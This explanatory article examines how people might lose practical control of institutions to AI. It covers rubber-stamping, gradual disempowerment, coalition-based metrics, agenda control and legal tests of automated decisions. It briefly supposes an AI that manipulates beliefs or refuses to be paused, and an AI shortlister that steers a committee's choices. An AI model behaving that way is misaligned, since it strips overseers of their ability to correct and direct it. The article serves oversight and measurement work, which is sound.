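# Indicators that people are losing practical control of institutions to AI

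## What practical control of an institution means

Banks, courts, hospitals and government agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank cases and to draft and sometimes make decisions, while people still hold the offices and sign the papers. Formal authority is the legal or official right to decide, even if no one uses it or could use it. Practical control is the ability of the people responsible for an institution to determine, correct and reverse what it does. People can keep all of the formal authority in an institution and still lose practical control of it.

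A credit officer at a bank might review loan applications that a statistical model has already scored and ranked, each with a recommendation to lend or refuse. No loan goes out without her signature, and she can overrule the model whenever she likes. If she has two hundred files a day, she has about two minutes for each. If she changes three results in a year of some 50,000 files, she has full formal authority but may have almost no practical control. Her signatures would look the same if she had read every file carefully and found the model right 49,997 times, in which case she might have considerable control, but two minutes a file makes that hard to believe.

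### Why people with authority rubber-stamp

The officer need not be lazy. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, gave an economic account of her position with no machine in it. They set formal authority against "real authority", meaning effective control over decisions, and modelled a superior and a subordinate who must choose a project. The superior finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A superior who knows the values picks her own favourite. A superior who does not know them accepts the subordinate's proposal, because a guess of her own would probably turn out worse. Her expected payoff is

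E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

B is the value to her of her favourite project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is the value she gives up to inform herself. The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate has made the decision and she rubber-stamps it, which happens with probability (1 − E)·e.

Aghion and Tirole were writing about people, but the credit officer fits the superior's role and the scoring model fits the subordinate's. If she properly examines one file in twenty (E = 0.05) and the model nearly always has a recommendation (e close to 1), the model's recommendation decides about 95% of the loans, though she could have refused any of them. The harm to the bank depends on α, which measures how closely the model's ranking matches the bank's aims. If the match is almost perfect, the model does little damage and signing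 quickly is sensible. Overload and urgency both lower E, so telling the officer to be more careful will achieve little while her workload stays the same.

European law and its regulators have started to distinguish formally approving a decision from actually controlling it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process becomes equivalent to an automated one when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but, according to EDPS, frequently followed the tool. "Frequently" is not a measurement, and officers who judged each case themselves would also often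 agree with a tool that was usually right.

In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. Baum and Laux (2026) cite the ruling in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, their analysis of human involvement in AI systems. In an experiment by EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission, banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed advice from a system not programmed to be fair just as readily as advice from one that was.

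### The gradual disempowerment argument

A bank that signs whatever its model recommends has a problem, but the wider worry is that the same thing could happen across most institutions at once. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its institutions, without any sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument at length, starting with why economies and states have served ordinary people as well as they have.

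People control institutions partly through explicit means such as voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on an implicit source of control, which is that institutions have needed people in order to function. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and it needs most citizens to comply without being forced, so it has reasons to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders. Firms need workers, whose wages (around 60% of US national output for over a century) return to firms as demand for things that people want. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it. The nearest precedent for such a society is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and so can give less attention to the people it governs.

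AI weakens institutions' dependence on people. If machines do most of the work, they also generate most of the tax revenue, and they can staff government offices and much of the security apparatus. Elections may continue, but governments risk less by ignoring what voters want. Competition pushes in the same direction, since a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that does not. People also cannot count on one institution to rescue them from another. For example, if the state redistributes AI profits to citizens who no longer earn wages, those citizens come to depend on the state while it depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with people unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and possibly with human extinction.

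The historical half of this argument rests on scholarship about taxation, war and representation. The half about AI is conjecture, and critics dispute several of its steps. One of its predictions is that people will keep their offices after losing the influence that went with them. This prediction bears directly on institutions today, and people can check it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a parliament in the credit officer's position, where politicians still pass the laws but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is.

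### When delegation becomes loss of control

Delegating decisions is not always harmful. Ministers have always delegated to civil servants, boards to managers, and tax offices to printed tables. Aghion and Tirole observe that a country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. They also describe benefits of delegation. A subordinate who expects not to be overruled works harder to find things out, and the superior has fewer files to read. They call the drawback a "loss of control", but they mean only that the superior gives up the choice of project.

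A stronger loss of control begins when the people responsible can no longer notice that something is going wrong, correct it, or take back what they handed over. The cost g(E) in the formula helps distinguish this from delegation. A superior has only delegated if she could still inform herself by making the effort. If nobody at the bank still knows how to judge a borrower from the papers, or if there are more loans than a human staff could read, no effort she could realistically make will raise E very far. Her signature is still valid, but it no longer guarantees an informed check of the loan.

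People can lose practical control of an institution without anyone deciding that they should. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research organisation RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux points out that each decision to delegate may make sense on its own, while thousands or millions of them together leave no human deciding anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how delegating to AI leads to more delegation. Once AI sets the pace of business, a firm needs more AI to keep up, its staff lose the skills to take over again, and switching the AI off becomes ruinously expensive. The paper compares the result to a power grid, which no country could shut down without immense harm.

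Practical control of an institution consists of several abilities, and dependence on a system can take away some of them while leaving others. Modern countries, for example, can no longer do without their electricity grids, but engineers still set the voltage, reroute the current and repair the lines.

### Five abilities

Practical control divides into at least five abilities that can fail separately.

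*Deciding* means that people settle the outcomes that matter, including which options are considered. Boudreaux calls it "agenda control" when people lose this power without seeing it happen. If the model screens out applications before they reach the credit officer, for example, she cannot overrule refusals she never sees.

*Checking* means that reviewers can recognise wrong outputs and have the authority to change them. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

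*Keeping up* means the institution has enough people and hours to examine what its machines produce as fast as they produce it.

*Working without the machine* means that staff could carry on the essential work themselves if the system failed or its supplier withdrew it.

*Stopping or undoing* means that people can halt an automated process, or reverse what it has done, without unacceptable expense or disruption and before the damage is permanent.

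A bank might be able to switch off its scoring model in a minute but have no one who could assess a loan the next morning, so in practice no manager will switch it off. The abilities that control requires also weaken one another. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise AI agents, systems that plan and carry out chains of actions with little direction. It is a position paper, and its evidence comes from several fields and varies in strength. It describes three distinct failures: users stop attending to what they approve when an agent repeatedly asks for permission, agents generate intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them properly, and long use erodes the skills that reviewers need. A remedy for one failure, such as more staff, may do nothing for another.

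### Approving, watching and setting goals

The abilities an institution needs most depend on how closely its people supervise the AI system. They may approve each action before it takes effect, watch the system run and step in when something looks wrong, or only set goals and limits and leave the rest to the system.

Baum and Laux distinguish approving from watching by what happens if the person does nothing. A person who approves is a "gate", because the process yields no decision without her contribution. A person who watches is a "switch", because the system produces decisions by default and she can prevent or change them. At the bank, the officer who must sign every loan is a gate. If loans instead went out automatically after an hour unless she blocked them, she would be a switch, and her silence would count as approval. If she only set the lending rules and looked at the results each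 month, she would be exercising what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. They add the condition that the person must be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits, since a limit that nobody can revise is part of the machine's design.

Baum and Laux reject ranking the three by how much control they leave, with approval at the top, because someone who clicks "approve" without judgement is not overseeing anything, and a well-prepared watcher may protect people better. Some evidence on how people use Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, fits their view. According to company figures reproduced by CFA UK, a professional body for investment staff, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests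 that they are watching it even when they don't approve each action. The figures don't measure whether their interruptions catch the errors that matter.

Much of the work with such agents is already close to goal-setting. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each instruction led to around ten actions by the agent, or about sixteen when the agent also made most of the planning decisions. These are one company's measurements of its own product, and they cover only interactive sessions. They show who made the decisions but not who could have decided differently.

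Institutions in other industries may follow. Almost all the people interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described approval as the present default, and many expected a move to watching as confidence in the systems grew. One of them, speaking about the energy industry, expected to "incrementally release the human". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* divides the range more finely into five roles for the user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer) and treats the choice among them as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make that choice freely, but a bank whose competitors approve loans in seconds may have much less choice.

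### Indicators, leading and lagging

No instrument measures practical control directly. Kulveit and colleagues, who propose metrics of their own, concede that many social systems have no external reference point to measure against, and RAND's researchers use a mathematical model instead. In an actual institution, people usually rely on indicators, which are quantities they can observe repeatedly in place of something they cannot observe directly. Examples are the minutes the credit officer spends on each file and the proportion of recommendations she changes. Repeated observation matters because two minutes a file means little by itself, while a fall from twenty minutes to two over three years needs explaining.

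A leading indicator changes before the harm it warns of, and a lagging indicator changes only afterwards. At the bank, the minutes the officer spends on each file might start falling in the spring, while defaults on bad loans, or court rulings for people the bank wrongly refused, might not appear until two years later. The lagging figures are stronger evidence because they count damage that has already happened. The leading figure gives the bank time to act, but it also raises false alarms, because minutes per file will also fall if new software fetches documents the officer used to find herself.

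Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on the harm being tracked. A decline in the staff's ability to assess loans by hand is a leading indicator of chaos when the automated system fails, but a lagging indicator of the automation that caused the decline. Lagging indicators are adequate for most failures at a bank, because the bank can write off the loans and change its rules. But by the time a lagging indicator registers an irreversible loss of control, the staff who could have taken the work back may be gone.

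## Two proposals for measuring human influence

Two groups of researchers have proposed ways to measure how much influence people still have. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a list of statistics for a whole society, including AI's share of economic output. Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon of RAND look at a single decision and count the groups of people and machines that could settle it.

### AI's share of the economy

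Kulveit and colleagues propose that gross domestic product (GDP) figures show AI as a category separate from labour and capital. National accountants split most of GDP between workers and the owners of capital. Nobody pays wages to an AI system, so the income it generates counts as capital income for people or companies. When a bank replaces twenty credit officers with a scoring model, their wages become profit for the bank and fees for the model's supplier, and labour's share of GDP falls slightly. That share would also fall if the bank cut the officers' pay, and a separate category for AI would distinguish the two cases.

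Nobody can fill in that category yet. Highfill and Samuels (2026) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, write in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the accounts have no line for AI. The updated international standard lists AI only as a sub-item of computer software, according to the IMF's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*. When national accountants discussed giving AI its own asset class, some doubted they could find the data, according to a UN Statistics Division summary of their comments.

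The valuation rules would also limit how well the sub-item could measure control. Accountants value purchased software at its market price and software built in-house at its production cost. If a bank built one model to decide every loan application and another to sort mail, and both cost the same to build, they would enter the accounts at the same value.

Economists can estimate the size of the AI industry, which is a different quantity. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) puts it at about $250 billion in the United States in 2025, or a little under 1% of GDP. An official estimate would probably be a satellite account, a supplementary set of tables about one part of the economy. To build one, statisticians start from tables of what each industry makes and who buys it, pick out the relevant products and add up their value. SUERF's *Measuring AI's Direct Contribution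 to US GDP* gives two results of this method, 1.8% of US GDP in 2022 for the marine economy and 10% for the digital economy. In June 2026, BEA announced that it would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year (BEA, 2026).

Even the AI industry's size is hard to measure. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, point out that much of the hardware in American data centres comes from abroad, so investment figures overstate what AI adds to domestic output. The large technology companies do not report their AI revenue separately, and it is often impossible to identify which services contain AI. The difficulty of identifying these services matters most for control, which depends on what AI does inside a bank or ministry and very little on how much its makers sell.

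Falling prices make the GDP share misleading in another way. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the AI sector's output, adjusted for quality, grew by roughly 2,600% a year, or 27-fold. If prices fell by the same factor, AI's share of GDP would stay the same while AI produced 27 times as much. A model that scores loan applications for a fraction of a cent each could decide all of a country's lending and add almost nothing to its GDP.

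### Decisions, purchases, laws and content

The metric closest to practical control is the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, but the nearest available figures measure adoption. Just over 21% of US businesses reported using AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to the technology news site TechInformed, citing Census Bureau survey data. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) add in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. An adoption survey counts a firm that drafts its advertisements with AI the same as one that lets AI set its prices.

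Researchers could ask about decisions directly in a survey, but they would have to define "major" and "mainly". Board minutes would not help much, because they show who approved a merger but not who found the target, valued it or wrote the briefing. Anthropic used a classifier to attribute the decisions in coding sessions to the person or the agent. This suggests that a count is feasible where a complete record of the work exists, but few boardrooms keep one.

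Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking unsupervised AI spending, meaning money that AI systems spend without human oversight. Payment records show who paid whom and how much, but they do not normally show whether a person reviewed the purchase first. Figures for investment in AI don't measure this spending either, because they count money that people spend on the technology. Carpinelli and colleagues report, for example, that US investment in information-processing equipment and software grew at an annual rate of 36% in the first quarter of 2025. Banks and card networks could measure unsupervised spending if AI agents had to identify themselves when they paid, but someone would still have to decide what counts as supervision. If an advertiser sets a monthly budget and software then bids for thousands of advertising slots a day, a person has approved the total but not each purchase.

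Legislative complexity is the easiest of these metrics to obtain. Statutes are public, and anyone can count their words, cross-references and nested exceptions, including in laws passed well before modern AI. Complexity matters because legislators who cannot follow a bill without AI depend on the AI's explanation of it. But laws grew longer for many decades without AI, so only a clear break from that trend would be good evidence of AI influence, and even then a financial crisis or a new coalition government might explain it. AI could also make laws shorter and clearer while gaining influence over their content.

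For culture, the proposed metric is the AI share of widely consumed content. Measuring it requires data on both what people consume and how it was made. Platforms know what their users watch and read, but usually only an item's creator knows how it was made. Researchers can try to classify the most popular articles or videos in a month, but detection software makes mistakes, and many items are partly human-made. The metric should also weight items by audience, so that one machine-written song that everybody hears counts for more than a million machine-written pages that nobody opens.

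Kulveit and colleagues finally ask for measures of interaction effects, in which AI's influence in one area produces influence in another. The *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, a newsletter on the subject, used to illustrate such effects with AI systems that lobby politicians. It now observes that people with an economic interest in AI are already turning that interest into political influence. Lobbying registers and campaign finance records could show how much money the industry puts into politics, but not how much influence over policy it gets in return, which is harder to measure. These records would also not separate the influence of AI systems from that of AI companies' owners, who can gain power over a government without any AI system gaining it.

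### Adoption and disempowerment

*Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard based on the idea of gradual disempowerment. It aims to monitor AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems through a small panel of key indicators and a feed of news about AI in government, business and society. Nobody has collected data for most of the metrics above, so the dashboard cannot display them. The news feed is a weak substitute because the number of stories depends on what journalists find interesting. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, pointed to a more ambitious project, a Gradual Disempowerment Index that would track how much agency people are losing.

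Better data would not solve a more basic problem. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed metrics do not distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If programmers have AI write all their code, they may have lost control of their software, or they may be building things they could not have built before. The AI share of code is 100% in both cases. This objection applies to nearly all of Kulveit and colleagues' metrics. It applies less to their decision metric, but a board might hand a decision to AI and keep every means of taking it back.

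The post suggests adding interviews and asking people whether they feel disempowered. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence on how far to trust the answers. It analyses a large number of real conversations with AI assistants for signs of disempowerment, such as users who treat the AI as an authority or who appear to follow its script for a personal decision word for word. According to *Disempowerment patterns*, Anthropic's summary of the study, users tended to rate these exchanges favourably at the time, but poorly once they seemed to have acted on them. Potentially disempowering conversations also became more common over time, for reasons that remain uncertain. The study concerns individuals' private lives, but if officials are like other users, a satisfaction survey would miss the problem until something had gone wrong.

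### Counting who can settle a decision

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) avoids the adoption problem by asking who has the power to decide. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. A coalition is any set of participants, even if they have never spoken to each other. It is decisive if its members can settle an outcome by agreeing, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if any one member left. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any four members form a decisive coalition, but not a minimal one, because three are enough.

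Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups can settle which matters;
- the size of the minimal coalitions, or how few participants it takes;
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, or how many of those participants are people and how many are AI systems.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which AI could reduce human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in deciding. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain a say. In AI agenda control, AI systems decide which options reach the people who choose. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux treat this state as the point of irreversibility and suggest that governments monitor how far away it is.

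### A committee of five

The following example is an illustration and does not come from Moon and Boudreaux. Five people sit on a committee that decides by majority. Any three of them can settle a matter, and there are ten ways to choose three people out of five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. The committee then replaces its members with AI systems one at a time. There are always ten minimal coalitions of three, but their composition changes:

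| AI members | All human | One AI | Two AI | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first replacement gives AI one seat in five but removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. With two AI members, the three people can still win a vote without AI support, but only if they all agree. With three, the AI systems can decide a vote alone, and the people no longer can. Each replacement raises the AI share of seats by the same 20 percentage points, so tracking only that share would miss these differences.

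This is AI enfranchisement, and only the composition metric registers it. For an example of disenfranchisement, suppose the committee gives some of its work to software and abolishes two seats, leaving three people. Any two of them now form a majority, so there are three minimal coalitions of two. These coalitions are still all human, so an observer who checked only for machines among the deciders would find nothing wrong. The size and distribution metrics both show that fewer people now hold power.

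The table may understate the AI members' power because it treats them as separate voters. Two AI systems from the same supplier might well vote alike every time. If they do, their shared vote decides the result unless all three people vote the same way. Three people can vote yes or no in eight patterns, only two of which are unanimous. If all eight are equally likely, the AI pair decides the result 75% of the time with 40% of the seats.

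### Control by choosing the options

Suppose the committee again consists of five people. All ten minimal coalitions are then entirely human, and Moon and Boudreaux's three metrics show no loss of human influence. But the committee has 100 options to consider and no time to read them, so an AI system draws up a shortlist of five.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all five members would rank the 100 options in the same order if they read them. An AI system could get their 40th choice selected by shortlisting it with four options they like even less. The committee would then choose it unanimously. This works for any option with at least four others below it, so whoever controls the shortlist can obtain any result except the committee's four least favourite options, without taking away anyone's vote or changing any coalition.

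Agenda control can matter even if the AI system has no hidden aim. The system might rank the options by cost because someone once told it to, while the members care more about safety. They would pick the safest of five cheap options and never learn what else had been possible. In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes for this reason.

Counting the pairs of options that a coalition can decide between could detect the change. Social choice theorists often ask whether a coalition is decisive between two particular options. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), on how to combine the beliefs of several agents, similarly distinguishes coalitions that are "locally decisive" from those that are decisive in general. One hundred options make 4,950 pairs, but a shortlist of five makes only ten, so the committee's majorities can decide between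 just 0.2% of the original pairs. This calculation requires a list of all 100 options, which an institution may not have if it never sees the excluded ones. The institution could keep the rejected options and regularly show the committee a random few. If members often prefer a rejected option to the ones on the shortlist, decisions are being made for them when the shortlist is drawn up.

A right to reject the whole shortlist only partly protects the committee. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), which aims to help groups agree, models a mediator that proposes compromises for members to vote on. In its simplest version, each member has an ideal position and votes for a proposal if it is closer to that ideal than the current position is. Suppose the budget is 0 today and a member's ideal is 10. She will accept any proposal above 0 and below 20, so the mediator can win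 her vote with 19 as well as with 10. An AI mediator may be very good at helping groups agree, but the members' power to reject proposals still leaves it a wide range to choose from.

### Institutions without voters

The coalition model suits committees, which have members and a voting rule, but most institutions have neither. A hospital's decision to discharge a patient may involve a doctor, a bed manager, an insurer's rules and a risk score, and nobody votes. To count coalitions there, an analyst has to decide who the participants are, and two analysts could reach different counts for the same ward. Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics apply to a wide variety of decision-making processes, which is true in principle once someone has identified the participants.

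For the credit officer who signs 50,000 loan files a year and changes three, the result depends heavily on which coalitions the analyst lists. Under the bank's rules, she alone can approve or refuse a loan, so she is the sole member of the only minimal coalition. Composition is therefore 100% human, and it would stay 100% human if she stopped reading the files. If the analyst instead counts whoever settles the loans in practice, the model probably belongs in the coalition and may be its only member. To know that, the analyst needs to find out how often the officer overrules the model and whether she could recognise a bad recommendation, so the coalition count then only presents evidence gathered by other means.

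Counting human members also doesn't show whether they think for themselves. The parliament that Kulveit and colleagues describe, whose politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, would still consist entirely of human coalitions. If most members put the same question to the same AI model and vote as it advises, their hundreds of votes reflect a single judgement. They resemble the person described in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* who holds a remote control for the universe but has not gained much power, because they don't know what the buttons do.

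Boudreaux seems aware of the difficulty. When RAND's interviewer asked him for warning signs, he named how often people override AI recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and whether an AI system's authority covers one task or many. He did not mention coalitions. An institution can measure all three of his signs without deciding who counts as a voter.

### The end state and the thresholds

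The formal end state, in which a single coalition decides everything, is a poor warning sign by itself. A jury that must be unanimous has one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, and that coalition is decisive for every verdict. A company whose founder has the final say on everything also has one, the founder alone. People have not lost control of either to AI, and the jury spreads power about as evenly as any rule can. A single decisive coalition is alarming only if its members are AI systems or people who depend on them, so the distribution metric is useful mainly alongside composition.

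Showing that a loss of control is irreversible also takes more than a count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might have no such means in the end state. One, which follows from the model, is that AI systems would have to choose to give power back. The other two, lost skills and the cost of removing AI, could make a loss of control permanent long before any single coalition decided everything.

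Moon and Boudreaux make four recommendations. Researchers should evaluate new AI models for their effect on human decision-making, as they already evaluate them for dangerous capabilities. Policymakers should consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields such as the military and critical infrastructure. Organisations and governments should track the human composition of decisive coalitions over years. Organisations should test whether they could return to human decision-making. RAND is now developing "agency audits" to carry out the first recommendation.

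The proposed minimum is the easiest of the four to satisfy on paper. An institution can add people to a decisive coalition by requiring their signatures without giving them time to read what they sign. Formal measures of power can also go wrong when they are used as targets. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) uses a different measure, based on people's ability to attain their goals, and studies an AI system that tries to increase the total. Much of the resulting behaviour is desirable, but the system might also manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to let them pause it.

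A minimum would also have to say what kind of power people must keep. If the committee of three people and two AI members now needed four votes to act, every decisive coalition would include at least two people. That would satisfy a rule requiring human presence, and the AI members could not act without human votes. But the three people would also need an AI member's vote to do anything, even if they all agreed to remove the AI members.

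## The share of decisions made without human review

The automated share is the proportion of an institution's decisions that take effect without a person reviewing them. It is often easier to find out whether anyone reviewed a decision than to establish who took part in it, which counting coalitions requires. A high automated share doesn't prove that people have lost control, because a person may have written the rules the software applies. But in the unreviewed cases, people depend entirely on those rules and on noticing mistakes afterwards.

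### Counting by number and by stakes

The simplest version divides the number of unreviewed decisions by the number of all decisions. It treats a parking permit and a prison sentence alike. To correct for this, an analyst can give each decision a weight that reflects how much depends on it:

automated share by stakes = (sum of the weights of unreviewed decisions) ÷ (sum of the weights of all decisions)

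Suppose a bank makes 10,000 lending decisions a month. Software alone makes 9,500 small ones, such as raising a card limit by €200, and people make the other 500, which are mortgages and business loans. The automated share is 95% by count. If each mortgage or business loan counts 100 times as much as a small decision, to reflect its higher stakes, the automated share falls to about 16% (9,500 out of 9,500 + 50,000).

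Both figures are correct, but they give readers opposite impressions, so the bank's critics could publish the first and its press office the second.

The second figure depends heavily on the weights. Giving a large loan a weight of 10 instead of 100 makes the share by stakes 66%, and a weight of 1,000 makes it 2%. A bank would naturally base the weights on money, but €200 can matter a great deal to a customer who is about to miss the rent. The weighted share also hides that one piece of software made all 9,500 small decisions. An error in it could affect thousands of customers on the same day, while a dozen loan officers are unlikely to all make the same mistake. No set of weights is neutral, so an analyst should at least publish the weights next to the plain count and keep them fixed from year to year.

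The automated share of decisions can rise even when people still make every decision they made before. If a bank doubles its small automatic decisions from 9,500 to 19,000 and people keep deciding the same 500 loans, the automated share rises from 95% to 97%. Reports should therefore give the number of human decisions beside the percentage.

### What counts as a decision, a consequence and a review

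The definitions matter as much as the weights. The table recalculates the bank's automated share after changing one definition at a time.

| Definition | By count | By stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95% | 16% |
| Each large loan is ten decisions, nine of them automatic | 97% | 92% |
| Half of the reviews of large loans are too cursory to count | 98% | 58% |
| Only large loans are consequential | 0% | 0% |

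The second row splits each large loan into steps. Before an officer approves a mortgage, software may have checked the applicant's identity, valued the house, looked for fraud and calculated a score. If the loan's weight is spread evenly over ten such steps and the officer takes only the last, software handles nine-tenths of the weight. Both this even split and crediting the whole loan to the officer are arbitrary. The Bank of England's survey of financial firms avoids the problem by counting AI applications instead of decisions, but this gives an application that runs twice a year the same weight as one that runs every second.

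The third row depends on what counts as a review. A review is meaningful when the reviewer has the time, information, competence and authority to reach a different result. Many reviews do not meet this standard, and an institution's records seldom show which ones.

The last row includes only consequential decisions, which are those with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, an organisation or the public. An analyst who thinks that a card limit falls below that standard will find that the bank automates none of its consequential decisions, though a customer might think that a card limit meets the standard.

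### Where European law draws the line

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the EU, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), treats this as a ban in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

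In the case behind the SCHUFA ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen*, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but kept the inputs and their weighting secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the actual decisions.

The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with an insufficient score. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no detailed explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

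An analyst who follows the ruling has to count the decision as made when the agency's software produces the score, even if a bank employee later writes the refusal letter. The Court's criterion is close to a statistic, the proportion of low scores that end in refusal, but the Court did not say how high this proportion must be. It also did not measure the proportion, relying instead on the referring court's description, according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023). Like the credit officer's signatures, a high proportion could reflect either deference or genuine agreement. The difference matters a great deal for practical control, though it may not matter much for OQ's right to an explanation.

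The credit officer's case is slightly different because her bank built its own model and no outside agency is involved. It would probably depend on whether her part in the decision is substantial enough that the decision was not made "solely" by software.

### The British test and the amendments of 2026

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The legal commentary *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK's new automated decision-making rules* explains that anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. This has a similar effect to the SCHUFA ruling, because the more a score determines the decision, the harder it is to argue that the human involvement was meaningful.

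The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act defines human review more strictly than the old law but allows more decisions to be made without it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a permissive system with safeguards, in force since 5 February 2026. Before the Act passed, the legal charity Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that it would remove the existing right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, except for decisions using especially sensitive data. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement. A minister could therefore change the share of UK decisions counted as automated without any change in how those decisions are made.

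The EU is also amending its rule, Article 22. The European Commission proposed changes to it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, a draft compromise among member states dropped the proposal to weaken the article. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, an April 2026 explanatory note from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, keeps the ban and its limited exceptions but makes the contract exception easier to use by allowing an automated decision to be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The Council announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that negotiations on the final text come next, so the original Article 22 still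 applies.

Legal definitions are awkward to use for measurement because organisations adapt to them. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions for London's councils, notes that whether a decision counts as solely automated depends partly on human review. An organisation that wants to avoid the stricter rules for solely automated decisions therefore has a reason to add a reviewer. LOTI says the review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. But if the organisation keeps no evidence of what reviewers do, adding them lowers its reported automated share even if they never change a decision.

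### Billions of moderation decisions

Few institutions publish counts of their automated decisions. The largest exception is online platforms in the EU. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to give users a statement of reasons for each decision to remove or restrict their content, and to send a copy, without personal data, to a public database. Every statement must classify the decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated. The European Commission's technical guide to the database, *API and Schema*, lists these options without defining them. A separate field records whether software detected the content.

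In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous six months. Platforms classified 43% of the decisions as fully automated, or about 1.6 billion (nine million a day). The share had been 42% ten days earlier, but rounding alone could explain the difference.

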